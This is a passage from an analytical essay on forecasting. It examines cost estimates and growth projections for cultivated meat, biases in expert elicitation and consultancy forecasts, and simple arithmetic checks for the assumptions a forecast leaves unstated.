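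| Financing | Ten years at 7.5% interest | 4 or 30 years, no interest | Loans and shareholders' money |
| Cost per kilogram | $37, or $22 with hydrolysate | $22,421 to $6.43 | $437,000 to $1.95 |

Hygiene explains little of the difference between the cost estimates, though it caused a lot of argument. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, while animal cells take about a day, so a single microbe can ruin a batch. But buildings, including the clean rooms, add only $3 a kilogram in Humbird's model. His plant costs about $48,000 per tonne of yearly output and CE Delft's about $45,000, although most of CE Delft's figure is for vessels in which the cells mature into tissue, a stage Humbird left out. Sterility may matter more through lost batches. If a company discarded one batch in ten, the rest would cost about 11% more per kilogram.

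Most of the disagreement disappears when the assumptions match. With cheap growth factors and proteins, and with Humbird's financing assumptions, CE Delft's plant makes cells for about $13 a kilogram, compared with Humbird's own figure of $22 with cheap soya hydrolysate. These two figures differ by less than a factor of two, while the headline figures of $37 and $6.43 differ by a factor of almost six.

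### Extending a past fall in cost

Brennan and colleagues, writing for McKinsey, used the second method to estimate when cultivated meat would match ordinary meat on price. They first estimated that its cost could fall by 99.5%, from the low thousands of dollars a pound to under $5. Larger scale and better manufacturing would remove about three quarters of the cost, and research would remove most of the rest. To work out how long this would take, they assumed that the cost would fall as fast as that of genome sequencing, by 45% a year.

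The time needed follows from a short formula:

years = ln(share of cost remaining) / ln(1 − yearly fall)

A cost that falls 45% a year takes about 8.9 years to fall 99.5% (ln 0.005 / ln 0.55), so a fall that starts in 2021 reaches that level in 2030. Other yearly rates give very different dates for the same fall.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to fall by 99.5% | Date, starting in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
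| 45% | 8.9 | 2030 |
| 30% | 14.9 | 2036 |
| 20% | 23.7 | 2045 |
| 10% | 50.3 | 2071 |

The analogy therefore determines the date of price parity. A fall of 30% a year for fifteen years would be extraordinary, but it would have moved McKinsey's date by six years.

Brennan and colleagues supported the analogy with a chart on which the cost of cultivated meat had fallen even faster than that of sequencing. The chart has four points, all taken from press reports: a burger for about $300,000 in 2013, a meatball at $20,000 a pound in 2016, chicken at $150 a pound in 2019, and a four-ounce chicken breast for $4 in 2021. The chicken breast contained plant protein, so some of the fall came from using less cultivated meat. The starting point is also uncertain. If costs fell 45% a year from $1,000 a pound in 2021, they would still have been about $90 a pound in 2025, or $200 a kilogram. McKinsey's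 sales and tonnage for 2025 imply a price of only about $25 a kilogram. Using the chart's 2019 figure of $150 a pound as the 2021 cost gives about $30 a kilogram in 2025, much closer to that price, but then the cost would have reached $5 a pound by 2027.

A larger problem is that extending a past trend sets no lower limit on cost. Genome sequencing produces information and uses very little material. One member of the panel thought sequencing had plenty of room to improve because it had been far more expensive than the underlying cell processes. Meat consists largely of the nutrients fed to the cells, so the cost of those nutrients limits how cheap it can become. Dullaghan and Zhang report that Humbird also estimated costs for a yeast factory, a process that companies have refined for decades, slowed to the pace of animal cells. Even that came to $3.87 a kilogram, and McKinsey's 45% line would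 fall below this figure in about 2032.

Growth factors may be a better match for sequencing. *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*, an essay by Yaman, who spent a few years in the industry, argues that growth factors carry information, which is easier to manipulate than mass. Biologists can change a cell to need less growth factor, but not to make its proteins from fewer amino acids.

### Solar panels or biofuels

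Optimists usually compare cultivated meat with solar panels, batteries and sequencing, while doubters compare it with biofuels and genetically modified crops, whose production has stayed limited.

The comparison with solar panels assumes that money and effort will solve the remaining problems and that somebody will keep paying until they do. Yaman defends both assumptions. Solar power took decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, and BP left the business in 2011 because it couldn't make money. Panels survived the expensive years partly because satellites and remote places needed them, and Yaman thinks blends of plant protein and a little cultivated meat could provide early income in the same way. But he concludes that full copies of meat at competitive prices may also take decades, so his comparison doesn't support McKinsey's date of 2030. Another panel member pointed out that even solar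 power, with generous subsidies, didn't grow fast enough to match a rise from 100,000 tonnes in about 2028 to 10 million by 2036. That rise would take growth of about 78% a year.

Doubters who cite biofuels need a different premise, that raw materials and biology limit how far costs can fall. Rethink Priorities gives one version of the argument. Cars didn't copy horses and planes didn't copy birds, so they escaped those animals' limits. Cultivated meat still relies on animal cells, which grow slowly and need sterile conditions. Optimists answer that a vessel doesn't have to grow a brain or ears. That saves feed, but the vessel lacks an animal's immune system.

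Genetically modified crops work, but regulation and public opposition have limited where farmers grow them. Italy's ban on cultivated meat is a similar obstacle, and cheaper amino acids would not remove it.

Rethink Priorities complains that neither side has explained why its favourite cases turned out as they did. One useful test is how much of the cost comes from raw materials. In Humbird's basic case, nutrients are $22 of the $37, which resembles biofuels, where the crop is a large part of the cost. With soya hydrolysate, nutrients fall to about $6 of $22 and the factory accounts for more than half. Better factories could then bring costs down, as they did for solar panels. Which comparison fits therefore depends partly on the price of amino acids.

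Results from large vessels would also help. Dullaghan said he would change his mind if someone filled more than a quarter of a 20,000-litre vessel with cells, or made very large batches without pharmaceutical clean rooms. The company Future Meat has claimed to reach 36%, but in an 800-litre facility.

### Whether the panel mistook conditions for predictions

Manheim, who reviewed the panel's forecasts, objected mainly that Rethink Priorities had presented conditional cost estimates as predictions. In particular, it had not made clear that the highest figures were calculated from prices at the time. A reader could easily have mistaken $437,000 or $22,421 in a list of estimates for a forecast.

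Manheim is right about what these analyses can show, but it is less clear that the mistake made the panel too pessimistic. The members who gave cost analyses as a reason for doubt mostly cited Humbird, whose $37 figure already assumes improved cells, an industry of 100,000 tonnes and growth factors thousands of times cheaper than those on sale, rather than 2021 conditions. Manheim also noted that the price of FGF2 had since fallen by a factor of about 100. That invalidates the baseline figures in the other two analyses, but Humbird had already allowed for such a fall.

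The $37 figure is the cost of one design, not a floor for all designs. Yaman compares cost modelling to looking for a path through a mountain range. Finding a path proves that one exists, but failing to find one proves little. Humbird modelled cells floating in stirred tanks. Cells fixed to a surface can grow much more densely, and fat cells can swell after they stop dividing, which adds weight that his model doesn't count. CE Delft's $6.43 doesn't prove that production at that cost is possible, because several steps in the estimate rest on what companies said they expected to achieve.

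Forecasters can avoid the error Manheim described by estimating how likely the conditions behind a cost estimate are to hold, as Forecaster 2 did. Forecaster 4 came closer to making the error, citing Humbird as a reason to think that cheap cultivated meat might be impossible. Optimists made it too, as in Just Food's headline that cultivated meat could be cost-competitive by 2030, which was based on the most favourable of CE Delft's scenarios.

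### Costs since 2021

New amino acid prices have changed the cost estimates most. The Good Food Institute's *Amino acid cost and supply chain analysis for cultivated meat* (2025) collected quotes from suppliers and found prices up to ten times lower than Humbird's. The institute promotes alternatives to conventional meat and commissioned CE Delft's study, but suppliers' quotes are easier to check than a formula. The quotes are for food- and feed-grade amino acids, so the lower prices only help if cells grow well on those grades. The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison* puts the possible amino acid cost at under $5 per kilogram of meat. Replacing Humbird's $19 with $5 lowers his total to about $23, which is just below the $25 he set for an occasional food but still more than ten times CE Delft's benchmark for ordinary meat.

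Growth factors matter less to the cost of cultured meat than the attention they get suggests. *Engineered autocrine signaling eliminates muscle cell FGF2 requirements for cultured meat production* describes muscle cells that need no added FGF2, a growth factor that had made up over 60% of the cost of one cheap medium. In *Yeast-derived low-purity FGF2 supports bovine ESC and MSC aggregates in suspension*, researchers made FGF2 in yeast without the usual expensive purification, and cow cells grew with it. Both are laboratory results, and in Humbird's model even free growth factors would save only $3 a kilogram.

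Newer estimates of the total cost of cultivated meat still differ. The Unjournal's *Workshop* materials cite a 2022 projection by Garrison and colleagues of about $63 a kilogram. A 2024 analysis by Pasitka and colleagues, linked to the company Believer Meats, came to about $6 a pound, or $13 a kilogram. Pasitka and colleagues assumed continuous production, cheap hydrolysates, dense cultures and custom-built vessels.

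Some companies claim to make pure cells for less than $10 a kilogram, according to a 2025 report by investors in the industry. If they could do so at scale, costs would have fallen far faster than McKinsey expected, although sales have been far lower than it expected. The claims may leave out large expenses. In 2021 Future Meat claimed $17 a kilogram, but the figure was nearer $30 with buildings, equipment and labour included. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) describes major cost reductions in 2025, a year when several companies closed and others struggled to raise money.

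### The 2026 workshop

At its May 2026 workshop, The Unjournal asked participants to estimate the average cost of producing a kilogram of cultivated chicken in 2036. Its *Cultivated Meat Pivotal Questions* defines this cost in 2025 dollars, before any mixing with plant protein. The cost includes the production facility, growth medium, energy and labour, but leaves out past research, packaging, distribution and profit.

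| Participant | Estimate for 2036, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Two anonymous participants | $1 and $5 |
| Elliot Swartz, GFI | $25 |
| Claire Bomkamp, GFI | $60 (range $30–90) |
| Stefano Lattanzi, head of the Italian company Bruno Cell | $100 |

Swartz's $25 is close to the $23 that Humbird's model gives with GFI's amino acid prices. Bomkamp works for the same organisation and has the same data, but her estimate is more than twice as high. She said she was less certain about the cost of production plants than of ingredients. Swartz also expected the medium to be cheap, and thought the open questions were how much each vessel would produce and what the plant would cost.

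The participants disagreed most clearly about hydrolysates. Aleksandra Fuchs, an Austrian engineer who works on them, thought they could replace nearly all the purified amino acids and cut the cost of the medium to $1 per kilogram of meat. Swartz and Bomkamp expected companies to use them only in part, because the cells would still need purified supplements. Another difficulty, according to *Microbial Hydrolysates as Amino Acid Source in Cell Culture Media*, is that extracts from yeast and bacteria vary from batch to batch. The Unjournal estimates that the disagreement over hydrolysates changes the projected cost of medium by a factor of three to five. If medium costs only a few dollars a kilogram, though, the disagreement can't explain the gap between $25 and $100.

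Gene-edited cells that make their own growth factors were another source of disagreement, because most published analyses leave them out. Fuchs gave them a 20% chance of success by 2036 but was certain that microbes or plants would produce growth factors cheaply enough by then. The Unjournal's summary also suggests that even Humbird may have been too optimistic, compared with what companies see when they rent production space today.

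The question covers only plants that make more than 2,000 tonnes a year, so answering it means assuming that such plants will exist. Companies are unlikely to keep a plant of that size running for long unless they can bear its costs. An estimate of $25 therefore applies to producers still operating in 2036, and it could be correct whether there are three such plants or three hundred.

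## Who makes the forecast and who pays for it

The highest cost estimate at the 2026 workshop came from Stefano Lattanzi, who runs a cultivated meat company, although his stake in the industry might have led him to give a low one. A stake in a technology can affect a forecast, but the size and even the direction of the effect are hard to guess. Measuring it requires asking similar questions of many experts with different jobs and comparing their answers.

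### What an expert's job does to the estimate

Energy researchers have done this. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 American and European experts estimated what five technologies would cost in 2030. The technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, biofuels, electricity from plant material, and carbon capture at power stations. Each expert gave a best case (the 10th percentile), a central estimate and a worst case (the 90th percentile). A simple ratio measures how unsure the expert was:

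uncertainty range = (worst case − best case) / central estimate

Someone who expects electricity to cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, with a best case of 8 cents and a worst case of 14, has a range of 0.6.

With other factors held constant, academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts in private companies, and Europeans gave ranges 12% narrower than Americans. The gap between academics and companies came mostly from the nuclear experts, and the regional gap mostly from biofuels. The technology could matter more. Ranges for carbon capture were 63% wider than for solar, perhaps because companies had built so few carbon capture plants.

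Which group was more optimistic depended on the technology. Academics gave lower best-case costs than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels. For solar, the two groups gave similar estimates. Nemet and colleagues suggest that experts judge from the experience nearest to them. Companies had installed many solar panels in both regions, so all the experts had similar evidence, while few people had recently worked on a new reactor. Because the gap between the groups varies by technology, adding a fixed percentage to an industry panel's cost estimates would not correct them.

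People who would sell a technology can be more pessimistic about its cost than outsiders are. In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) pooled the answers of 67 experts and found that, compared with academics, industry experts expected reactors to cost 32% more and public-sector experts expected them to cost 14% more.

These differences are small compared with the differences between individuals. Central estimates ran from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt of capacity, a 28-fold spread, partly because the experts were estimating for different reactor types and research budgets. In a panel of eight, replacing the most pessimistic answer with the most optimistic would move the average by about a third, which supports Manheim's complaint that the cultivated meat panel was too small. There is less support for his regret that its members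 never discussed their answers, because when seventeen of the nuclear experts met to discuss theirs, only a few changed them, and only by small amounts. But specialists may be less willing to change their answers than the generalists on the cultivated meat panel.

The nuclear experts also had to assume a level of public research spending. Anadón and colleagues found that the experts expected each doubling of the budget to cut costs by about 8%. In two of the three elicitations, experts recommended budgets ranging from 1.5 to 20 times current spending. They may well have been right that more money was needed, but they were recommending it for their own field. By their estimate of 8% per doubling, a budget 20 times as large would cut the cost of a reactor by about 30%.

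### Expertise and enthusiasm

Organisers usually want the most knowledgeable forecasters they can find, who may also be the most optimistic. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of ways to forecast new health technologies, cites Tichy's analysis of large Delphi surveys in Germany and Austria in the 1990s. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower. In a survey on AI by Karger and colleagues, AI experts similarly expected faster growth than economists did in the same scenario.

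Neither comparison shows which group was right. Enthusiasts may choose to work on a technology, or insiders may know things that outsiders don't. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts for 100 research projects with the results. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and the more confident ones did worse. But predicting the result of a social science study is a much narrower task than predicting a market decades ahead.

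Choosing a panel by reputation works no better. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer test questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings predicted the actual scores poorly.

Experts' home lives, as well as their professional backgrounds, can affect their forecasts. *The future(s) of unpaid work* asked experts in Britain and Japan how far machines could take over housework. The British men were notably optimistic and the Japanese men notably pessimistic. The researchers suggest that this reflects Japanese households, where women still do most of the housework. The sample was too small to say much about AI experts in general, but a survey of experts only in London would have missed the difference.

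### Interviews and briefings

How organisers collect the answers also matters. In the energy elicitations, experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, even though researchers had tried hard to prevent overconfidence in the written surveys. One of these surveys included a well-known chart of how badly scientists had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light.

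The ranges were wider because their best cases were lower. In the electricity example, a range a third wider could run from 6 cents to 14 instead of from 8 to 14. A good interviewer seems to get engineers to imagine breakthroughs more than obstacles, the opposite of what happened when Morgan asked his colleague about the drive to the airport. Nobody assigned the experts to a format at random, and Nemet and colleagues accept that the ranges may also be wider because experts who agree to a long interview already have a broader view.

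Interviews may therefore reveal little about the obstacles that stop people from buying something. To address this, Morgan and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that technical experts take turns with people who know about adoption and public policy, so that each group's judgements inform the other's. In a pilot study of a simpler version, they briefed some forecasters on the policy, economic and social factors that could shape a technology and gave others no help. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges.

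The wider ranges are probably an improvement, because actual outcomes have too often fallen outside experts' ranges. But widening a range takes no skill, and a very wide one is seldom useful, even though it will nearly always contain the outcome. The pilot also tested only the briefings, not the full exchange between the two groups. Its results are a reason to try the method on a real elicitation, but they are not enough to show that it makes forecasts more accurate.

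### What a consultancy gains from a large number

A firm that advises companies on entering markets has a reason to describe a market as worth entering. A meat company that expects cultivated meat to sell almost nothing by 2030 has little need for advice about it. Boston Consulting Group wrote its projection with an investment firm, and investors who already own shares in a young industry gain when others want to buy them. But a consultancy may lose clients if it leads them into a market that never appears.

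A forecaster's sources can also make a projection too hopeful. Sociologists have studied this most closely at Gartner, the largest of the "industry analysts", firms that sell assessments of computer products and their suppliers. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, describe how a Gartner analyst built up a network of customers who told him about their suppliers. At one conference he reported that a customer was £2 million over budget before it had begun to install a supplier's software. Customers have good reason to complain, and their complaints balance suppliers' sales pitches.

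When a technology has no customers yet, forecasters can't learn about its faults from them. In 2021, the people who knew most about cultivated meat were mostly developing it, investing in it or promoting it. CE Delft's lowest cost estimate depended on what companies said they expected to achieve, and the data in McKinsey's chart of falling costs came from press reports. Even a careful analyst with no stake in the result could reach an optimistic figure from such sources.

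Critics have accused Gartner of bias for years, especially over the Magic Quadrant, its chart ranking suppliers. One supplier's manager complained in an email that the analyst was vain and that his comments were wrong in every sentence. The supplier had received a poor rating, so the manager had a stake too. A Gartner analyst said that at least two colleagues and a manager reviewed everything the firm published, and that up to 17 people might review something controversial. Pollock and Williams did not test whether the rankings were biased. The reviews might catch one analyst's prejudice, but they would not remove an interest that the whole firm shares.

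Mistakes about the distant future may do analysts little harm. Pollock and Williams attended a talk in which a Gartner analyst reviewed his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked about courses taught partly online, and he said that part was coming. The audience laughed along with him at another failed prediction. Gartner defends its rankings of suppliers much harder, because customers use them to decide what to buy. A projection of a market ten years away is more like the prediction about campuses, although one talk can't show that firms never suffer for their errors.

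Journalists and start-ups can inflate the figure the public sees by quoting the largest estimate, even when every firm is honest. If ten firms estimate the same market without bias, and about two thirds of their estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, the largest will typically be about five times too high.

The main argument that McKinsey, BCG and Kearney's projections are biased is that the firms have a motive to make them high. The size of their figures doesn't prove bias, because an estimate of what happens if things go well should be larger than a forecast that includes the possibility of failure. Proving bias would require projections of the same market from firms with and without clients in the industry, or a long record of errors in one direction.

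### Interests behind the elicitations

The quantum survey has a plainer conflict of interest than any of the cultivated meat projections. Michele Mosca, who writes it with Marco Piani, is the chief executive of evolutionQ, which sells protection against the quantum computers that the survey asks about. The Global Risk Institute discloses this on the page for the 2024 report, describing evolutionQ as a provider of "quantum-safe cybersecurity solutions". Articles that cite the figures don't always repeat the disclosure. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*, for example, introduces them as a Global Risk Institute survey.

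An organiser with something to sell could influence the result by choosing the experts, wording the question or presenting the answers. Mosca and Piani have asked the same question since 2019 and give enough detail for an outsider to recalculate the averages, but readers can't check the choice of experts as easily. The headings on the Global Risk Institute's pages emphasise speed, describing quantum computers as "getting closer" in 2024 and the timeline as "accelerating" in 2025. The averages had risen, but seven of the 26 experts still put the ten-year chance below 5%, and another organiser might have emphasised the disagreement. None of this shows that the figures are too high. A bank may want protection even if the chance is 5%, so evolutionQ doesn't need an exaggerated number to make its case.

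The experts who answer may have interests of their own, since research money follows promising results. Sabbe and Parotte (2026) found an unusually frank example in interviews with nuclear experts about small modular reactors, which are cheaper to buy than large ones but less efficient. The experts valued public excitement about small reactors as a way to rebrand nuclear power and attract resources, and saw them as a step towards building large ones again. People can evidently support a promise in public for reasons other than believing it. They may be more candid in an elicitation, as the nuclear industry's high cost estimates suggest.

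Rethink Priorities commissioned the cultivated meat panel to guide donors who want to help farmed animals. Such donors would presumably like cultivated meat to succeed, so the panel's pessimistic forecasts are unlikely to have been an attempt to please them. Manheim and Seinkmane, who both thought the forecasts too low, blamed the method, the framing and old data, not a preference among the organisers for other ways of helping animals. The critics are not neutral either. Seinkmane works in the field that would receive the money, and Manheim acknowledged that his criticism of the framing partly reflected a view he had largely formed before Rethink Priorities did the work.

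### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can affect the outcome by changing what people do. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction in the 1960s that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady exponential rate. Companies believed him and paid for the research needed to keep up, which is partly why the prediction came true. Pollock and Williams warn that a widely shared vision can still fail because of new competitors, technical difficulties or unwilling users.

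An invented example shows the difference between influencing an outcome and fulfilling a forecast. Suppose the chance that a technology succeeds depends slightly on the probability that forecasters publish:

chance of success = 9% + 0.1 × published probability

Suppose a technology's chance of adoption is 9% plus 0.1 times the chance that forecasters publish, because a higher forecast makes investors more willing to pay. If forecasters publish 10%, the chance is 10% and the forecast is right. If they publish 50%, the chance rises to 14%, but the forecast is far too high. If they publish 1%, the chance falls to 9.1%. Forecasters could make almost any number come true by announcing it only if the multiplier were close to 1 instead of 0.1.

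Some forecasts become less accurate because people act on them. If the world changes its encryption because of the quantum survey, funding for a code-breaking machine may disappear, as Mølmer expected. The survey would then look too alarmist.

The Unjournal had the impression that the cultivated meat forecasts were influential among effective altruists and may have reduced funding. Manheim went further, writing that discussions since 2022 had revealed that Rethink Priorities' work decreased charitable funding, and that the forecast may have become self-fulfilling. Neither names a donor or gives a sum. The claim is plausible because Rethink Priorities wrote for these donors, but confirming it would require grant records from before and after 2022, or a donor willing to explain a funding decision.

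Even if donors withdrew, the effect on the panel's 2031 forecast would probably be small. The Bezos Earth Fund's $100 million for alternative proteins, a large gift for this field, would pay for less than a quarter of one of the ten plants needed to reach 100,000 tonnes. Donations could matter more by 2051, because cheap early research can help every company, and advocates can win public money many times larger than their own budgets. Manheim also thought donors had drawn the wrong lesson. A 9% chance of 50 million tonnes a year could justify a large investment, so other readers might have given more after seeing the same forecast.

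Pollock and Williams had better evidence of influence in a much smaller case, because one of them spent almost a year watching an English council choose a computer system. The council asked Gartner about its favourite supplier. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company, and one wrote that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. Another Gartner analyst later met the supplier, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into the earlier reply. The council still dropped the supplier soon afterwards. Some of the staff already had doubts, so Gartner's first reply may only have given them an argument.

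Consultancies' projections may attract investment, just as pessimistic forecasts may drive it away, but the evidence for both effects is thin. When Kearney published its projection in 2019, investors had put about $50 million into cultivated meat. They put in about $350 million in 2020 alone. Kearney may have encouraged some of them, but they could also see companies making progress, and the first commercial sale came that December. Seinkmane attributes the later slump to several causes too: the end of the hype, a general fall in biotechnology investment and the state of the economy. Even if the optimistic projections attracted some of the $3 billion that the industry had raised by 2025, that money did not make them come true.

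## How to find the assumptions a forecast leaves unstated

Readers can check a forecast's arithmetic, though they can rarely tell how far the forecaster's interests shaped it. A forecast that gives sales in both dollars and tonnes implies a price, and one that gives sales for two years implies a growth rate. Readers can check McKinsey's cultivated meat projection this way because Brennan and colleagues published dollars and tonnes for 2025 and 2030 in each of their three cases.

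### The price

Dividing sales by tonnes gives the price that each case assumes for 2030.

| Case | Sales | Tonnes | Price per kilogram | Left after an $11 production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 billion | 400,000 | $12.50 | $1.50 |
| Medium | $20 billion | 1.5 million | $13.30 | $2.30 |
| High | $25 billion | 2.1 million | $11.90 | $0.90 |

The chart's prices of $12–13 a kilogram are manufacturers' prices, according to a footnote, so shops would add their own margin. Brennan and colleagues expected production to cost just under $5 a pound, or $11 a kilogram. Rethink Priorities includes the gap between $11 and $12–13 among its examples of unsubstantiated, biased or contradictory claims by consultancies. The two figures don't contradict each other, since a manufacturer has to charge more than its costs. But the margin is thin unless the $11 already includes paying back the cost of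 the factories, which Brennan and colleagues don't specify.

The three prices are almost the same, and rounding could explain much of the difference. If "$5 billion" was rounded from anything between $4.5 billion and $5.5 billion, the low case's price lies between $11.25 and $13.75. McKinsey therefore seems to have assumed one price and varied only the tonnes. This is odd, because the high case has five times the volume of the low one, and Brennan and colleagues expected about three quarters of the cost reduction to come from larger scale and better manufacturing. Plants might be equally large in both cases, which would keep their running costs similar, but ingredient prices depend on how much the whole industry orders. By the rule Humbird fitted to amino acids, an industry one-fifth the size would pay about two and a half times as much for them.

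The prices also depend on buyers being willing to pay extra. Humbird put the production cost of ordinary meat at roughly $2 a kilogram, and the low case consists of burgers and sausages at $12.50, a premium of more than 500%. Brennan and colleagues argue that people already pay more for food they consider healthier or more sustainable, and chart premiums of about 50% to 310% for products such as organic milk and grass-fed beef. The $2 benchmark is low for beef, which costs more than chicken to produce, so the true premium would depend on which meats the product replaced.

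### Figures that disagree

The same number often appears in several parts of a publication, and comparing them takes a few minutes. McKinsey gives two tonnages for sales of $25 billion, 1.5 million in the text and 2.1 million in the chart. The text's tonnage implies a price of $16.70 a kilogram, well above the $11.90 implied by the chart's, so the mistake is probably in the text. It seems to combine the high case's sales with the medium case's tonnage.

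The shares of the world market don't match either. In a market of 531 million tonnes, 1.5 million is 0.28% and 2.1 million is 0.4%. The article's opening mentions "as much as a half of 1 percent", which would be 2.7 million tonnes. Later, Brennan and colleagues describe the factories for 1.5 million tonnes as what the industry needs "just to reach 1 percent of the protein market", but 1% would be 5.3 million tonnes. An estimate of how much the industry must build based on that sentence would be too low by a factor of 3.5.

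### The growth rate

McKinsey's low case grows from 1,000 tonnes in 2025 to 400,000 tonnes in 2030, or about 230% a year, compared with about 106% for the medium case and 95% for the high case. If the low case doubled every year, as the others roughly do, it would have to start at 12,500 tonnes to reach its 2030 figure. McKinsey may have estimated the two years separately, without checking the growth between them.

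These rates start from forecasts of 2025 volumes, which were far too high. Even if the industry sold 100 tonnes in 2025, a generous estimate, sales would have to grow about 425% a year to reach the low case in 2030 and about 630% a year to reach the high case.

A reader needs the growth records of other technologies to judge whether such growth is plausible. Dullaghan's essay for Metaculus gives growth rates for solar energy, electric cars, genetically modified crops, biofuels, margarine, nuclear power and lithium-ion batteries. Only Tesla's car sales had grown as fast as cultivated meat would need to, and Tesla is a single company that started from almost nothing. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and Donnelly's *EV batteries*, a blog post about a Bloomberg Green chart, contain other records.

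| What grew | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's car sales (Metaculus) | 2011–2021 | 158% |
| Electric-car batteries (Donnelly) | 2020–2023 | 72% |
| Solar energy worldwide (*How predictable is technological progress?*) | 1983–2013 | 42.5% |
| Solar modules (Donnelly) | 2020–2023 | 39% |
| All plant proteins, by weight (Metaculus) | 2013–2018 | 5.8% |

McKinsey's medium and high cases need growth of roughly 100% a year for five years in a row, a rate that Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* calls unprecedented for energy technologies. At solar energy's growth rate, the high case would rise from 75,000 tonnes in 2025 to about 440,000 tonnes in 2030, close to the low case.

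Comparing a small industry's growth with a large one's can mislead, because small volumes are easier to multiply. Dullaghan mentions Geltor, which makes collagen by fermentation and reported using 10,000 litres of fermentation in 2019, 100,000 in 2020 and "millions" in 2021. He thinks the newer plant-based burgers probably grew by more than 100% a year at first, but expects such growth to slow before a product reaches 1% of meat demand. The comparison should therefore be with industries of similar size.

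*Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted the S-shaped adoption curve to 1,750 national records of 112 technologies. The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which corresponds to early growth of about 17% a year. For the newest technologies in the data, first sold in 2011, the figure was 7.2 years, which corresponds to early growth of about 84% a year. All three of McKinsey's cases are faster than that.

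Greene and colleagues also found that technologies spread more slowly if they were complex, replaced an existing product or needed a feedstock, and cultivated meat has all three traits. They found that products spread faster if they were cheap or short-lived, and sausages are both. No combination of traits they tested explained more than 32% of the variation, so this is only a rough guide. Their data also leave out technologies that barely spread, which makes typical adoption look faster than it is.

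Even careful comparisons with past growth can reach opposite conclusions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* drew on the 60 largest electricity markets and concluded that climate scenarios overestimate how fast solar and wind can grow. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, used 120 historical growth curves to forecast solar power, and his median forecast for 2050 is higher than in nearly all the scenarios reviewed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. His 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours a year.

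In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) simulate thousands of possible growth paths based on how wind and solar power grew. This gives a range of outcomes, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. For a quick check, a forecast growth rate well above every past record is a reason to ask what would make this technology different.

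### What someone would have to build

For its medium case of 1.5 million tonnes, McKinsey estimates that the industry would need 220–440 million litres of vessels, 11 to 44 times the drug industry's 10–20 million. At the same litres per tonne, the high case would need 310–620 million litres, or 15 to 62 times as much as the drug industry has. McKinsey calculated these volumes from the productivity of cells at the time, but its projected price depends on better cells. Humbird's estimate of 10 million litres for 100,000 tonnes scales to 150 million litres for the medium case, so even with the cells he assumed, the industry would need 7 to 15 times the drug industry's capacity.

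At CE Delft's price of $450 million for a 10,000-tonne plant, the medium case would require 150 plants costing about $68 billion. Spread over the nine years from 2021 to 2029, that is $7.5 billion a year, more than twenty times what investors put into cultivated meat in 2020. Each plant would be seven to nine times larger than the largest animal-cell plant anyone had built, which held 250,000–350,000 litres.

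Construction times give a deadline that is easy to check. According to an industry estimate in Dullaghan's essay, a new commercial fermentation plant takes about 36 months to build, so it would need to be under construction by January 2027 to produce for the whole of 2030. Specialists at the May 2026 workshop thought few companies could pay for such a plant.

The drug industry is a small basis for comparison, though. George Peppou, of the cultivated meat company Vow, pointed out that 22 times the world's cell-culture capacity would fit inside one of Tesla's factories. The company Mosa Meat compared the vessels needed to replace all meat with those that hold the world's wine. Large tanks are ordinary industrial equipment, but keeping animal cells alive and free of microbes in them is much harder, and comparisons of volume leave out that difficulty.

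The same check shows a mistake in Dullaghan's own essay. He calculates that 40 million tonnes of cultivated meat would need 9.2 billion litres of capacity, which he describes as 42 times the drug industry's capacity. The drug industry has 10–20 million litres, so the correct multiple is 460 to 920. He seems to have divided by 220 million litres, McKinsey's figure for the capacity that cultivated meat would need.

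The supply of an ingredient can limit production more than factory capacity does. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) ran this check on solar panels made with the metal indium. Among 32 metals, the fastest growth in production over any 18-year period was 14.7% a year. If indium production grew at that rate, manufacturers could make at most 340 gigawatts of these panels in 2030. For cultivated meat, the supply of growth factors and similar proteins is in doubt. Brennan and colleagues concede that supplying them "might require the formation of an industry of its own".

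### The chain of steps

The five drivers of adoption that Brennan and colleagues list can be turned into conditions for the high case, roughly as follows:

1. People buy the product repeatedly.
2. No health scare or economic backlash stops it.
3. The production cost falls to about $11 a kilogram.
4. The big meat-eating countries allow it.
5. Companies raise the money and build the plants.

If five conditions are independent and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A reader who considers each condition separately may therefore be too optimistic about the whole.

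The calculation also works backwards. If a forecast depends on five steps, the fifth root of its probability is the average chance it implies for each step. The panel's 3% for a million tonnes by 2031 implies about 50% a step, and its 15% for 100,000 tonnes implies about 68%. Someone who thinks 3% is far too low can ask which of the five steps is much more likely than 50%.

As with the steps towards quantum drug discovery, multiplying the steps' probabilities is wrong if the steps depend on one another. If we know only that each of five steps has a 70% chance, the chance of all five happening could be anything from 0% to 70%.

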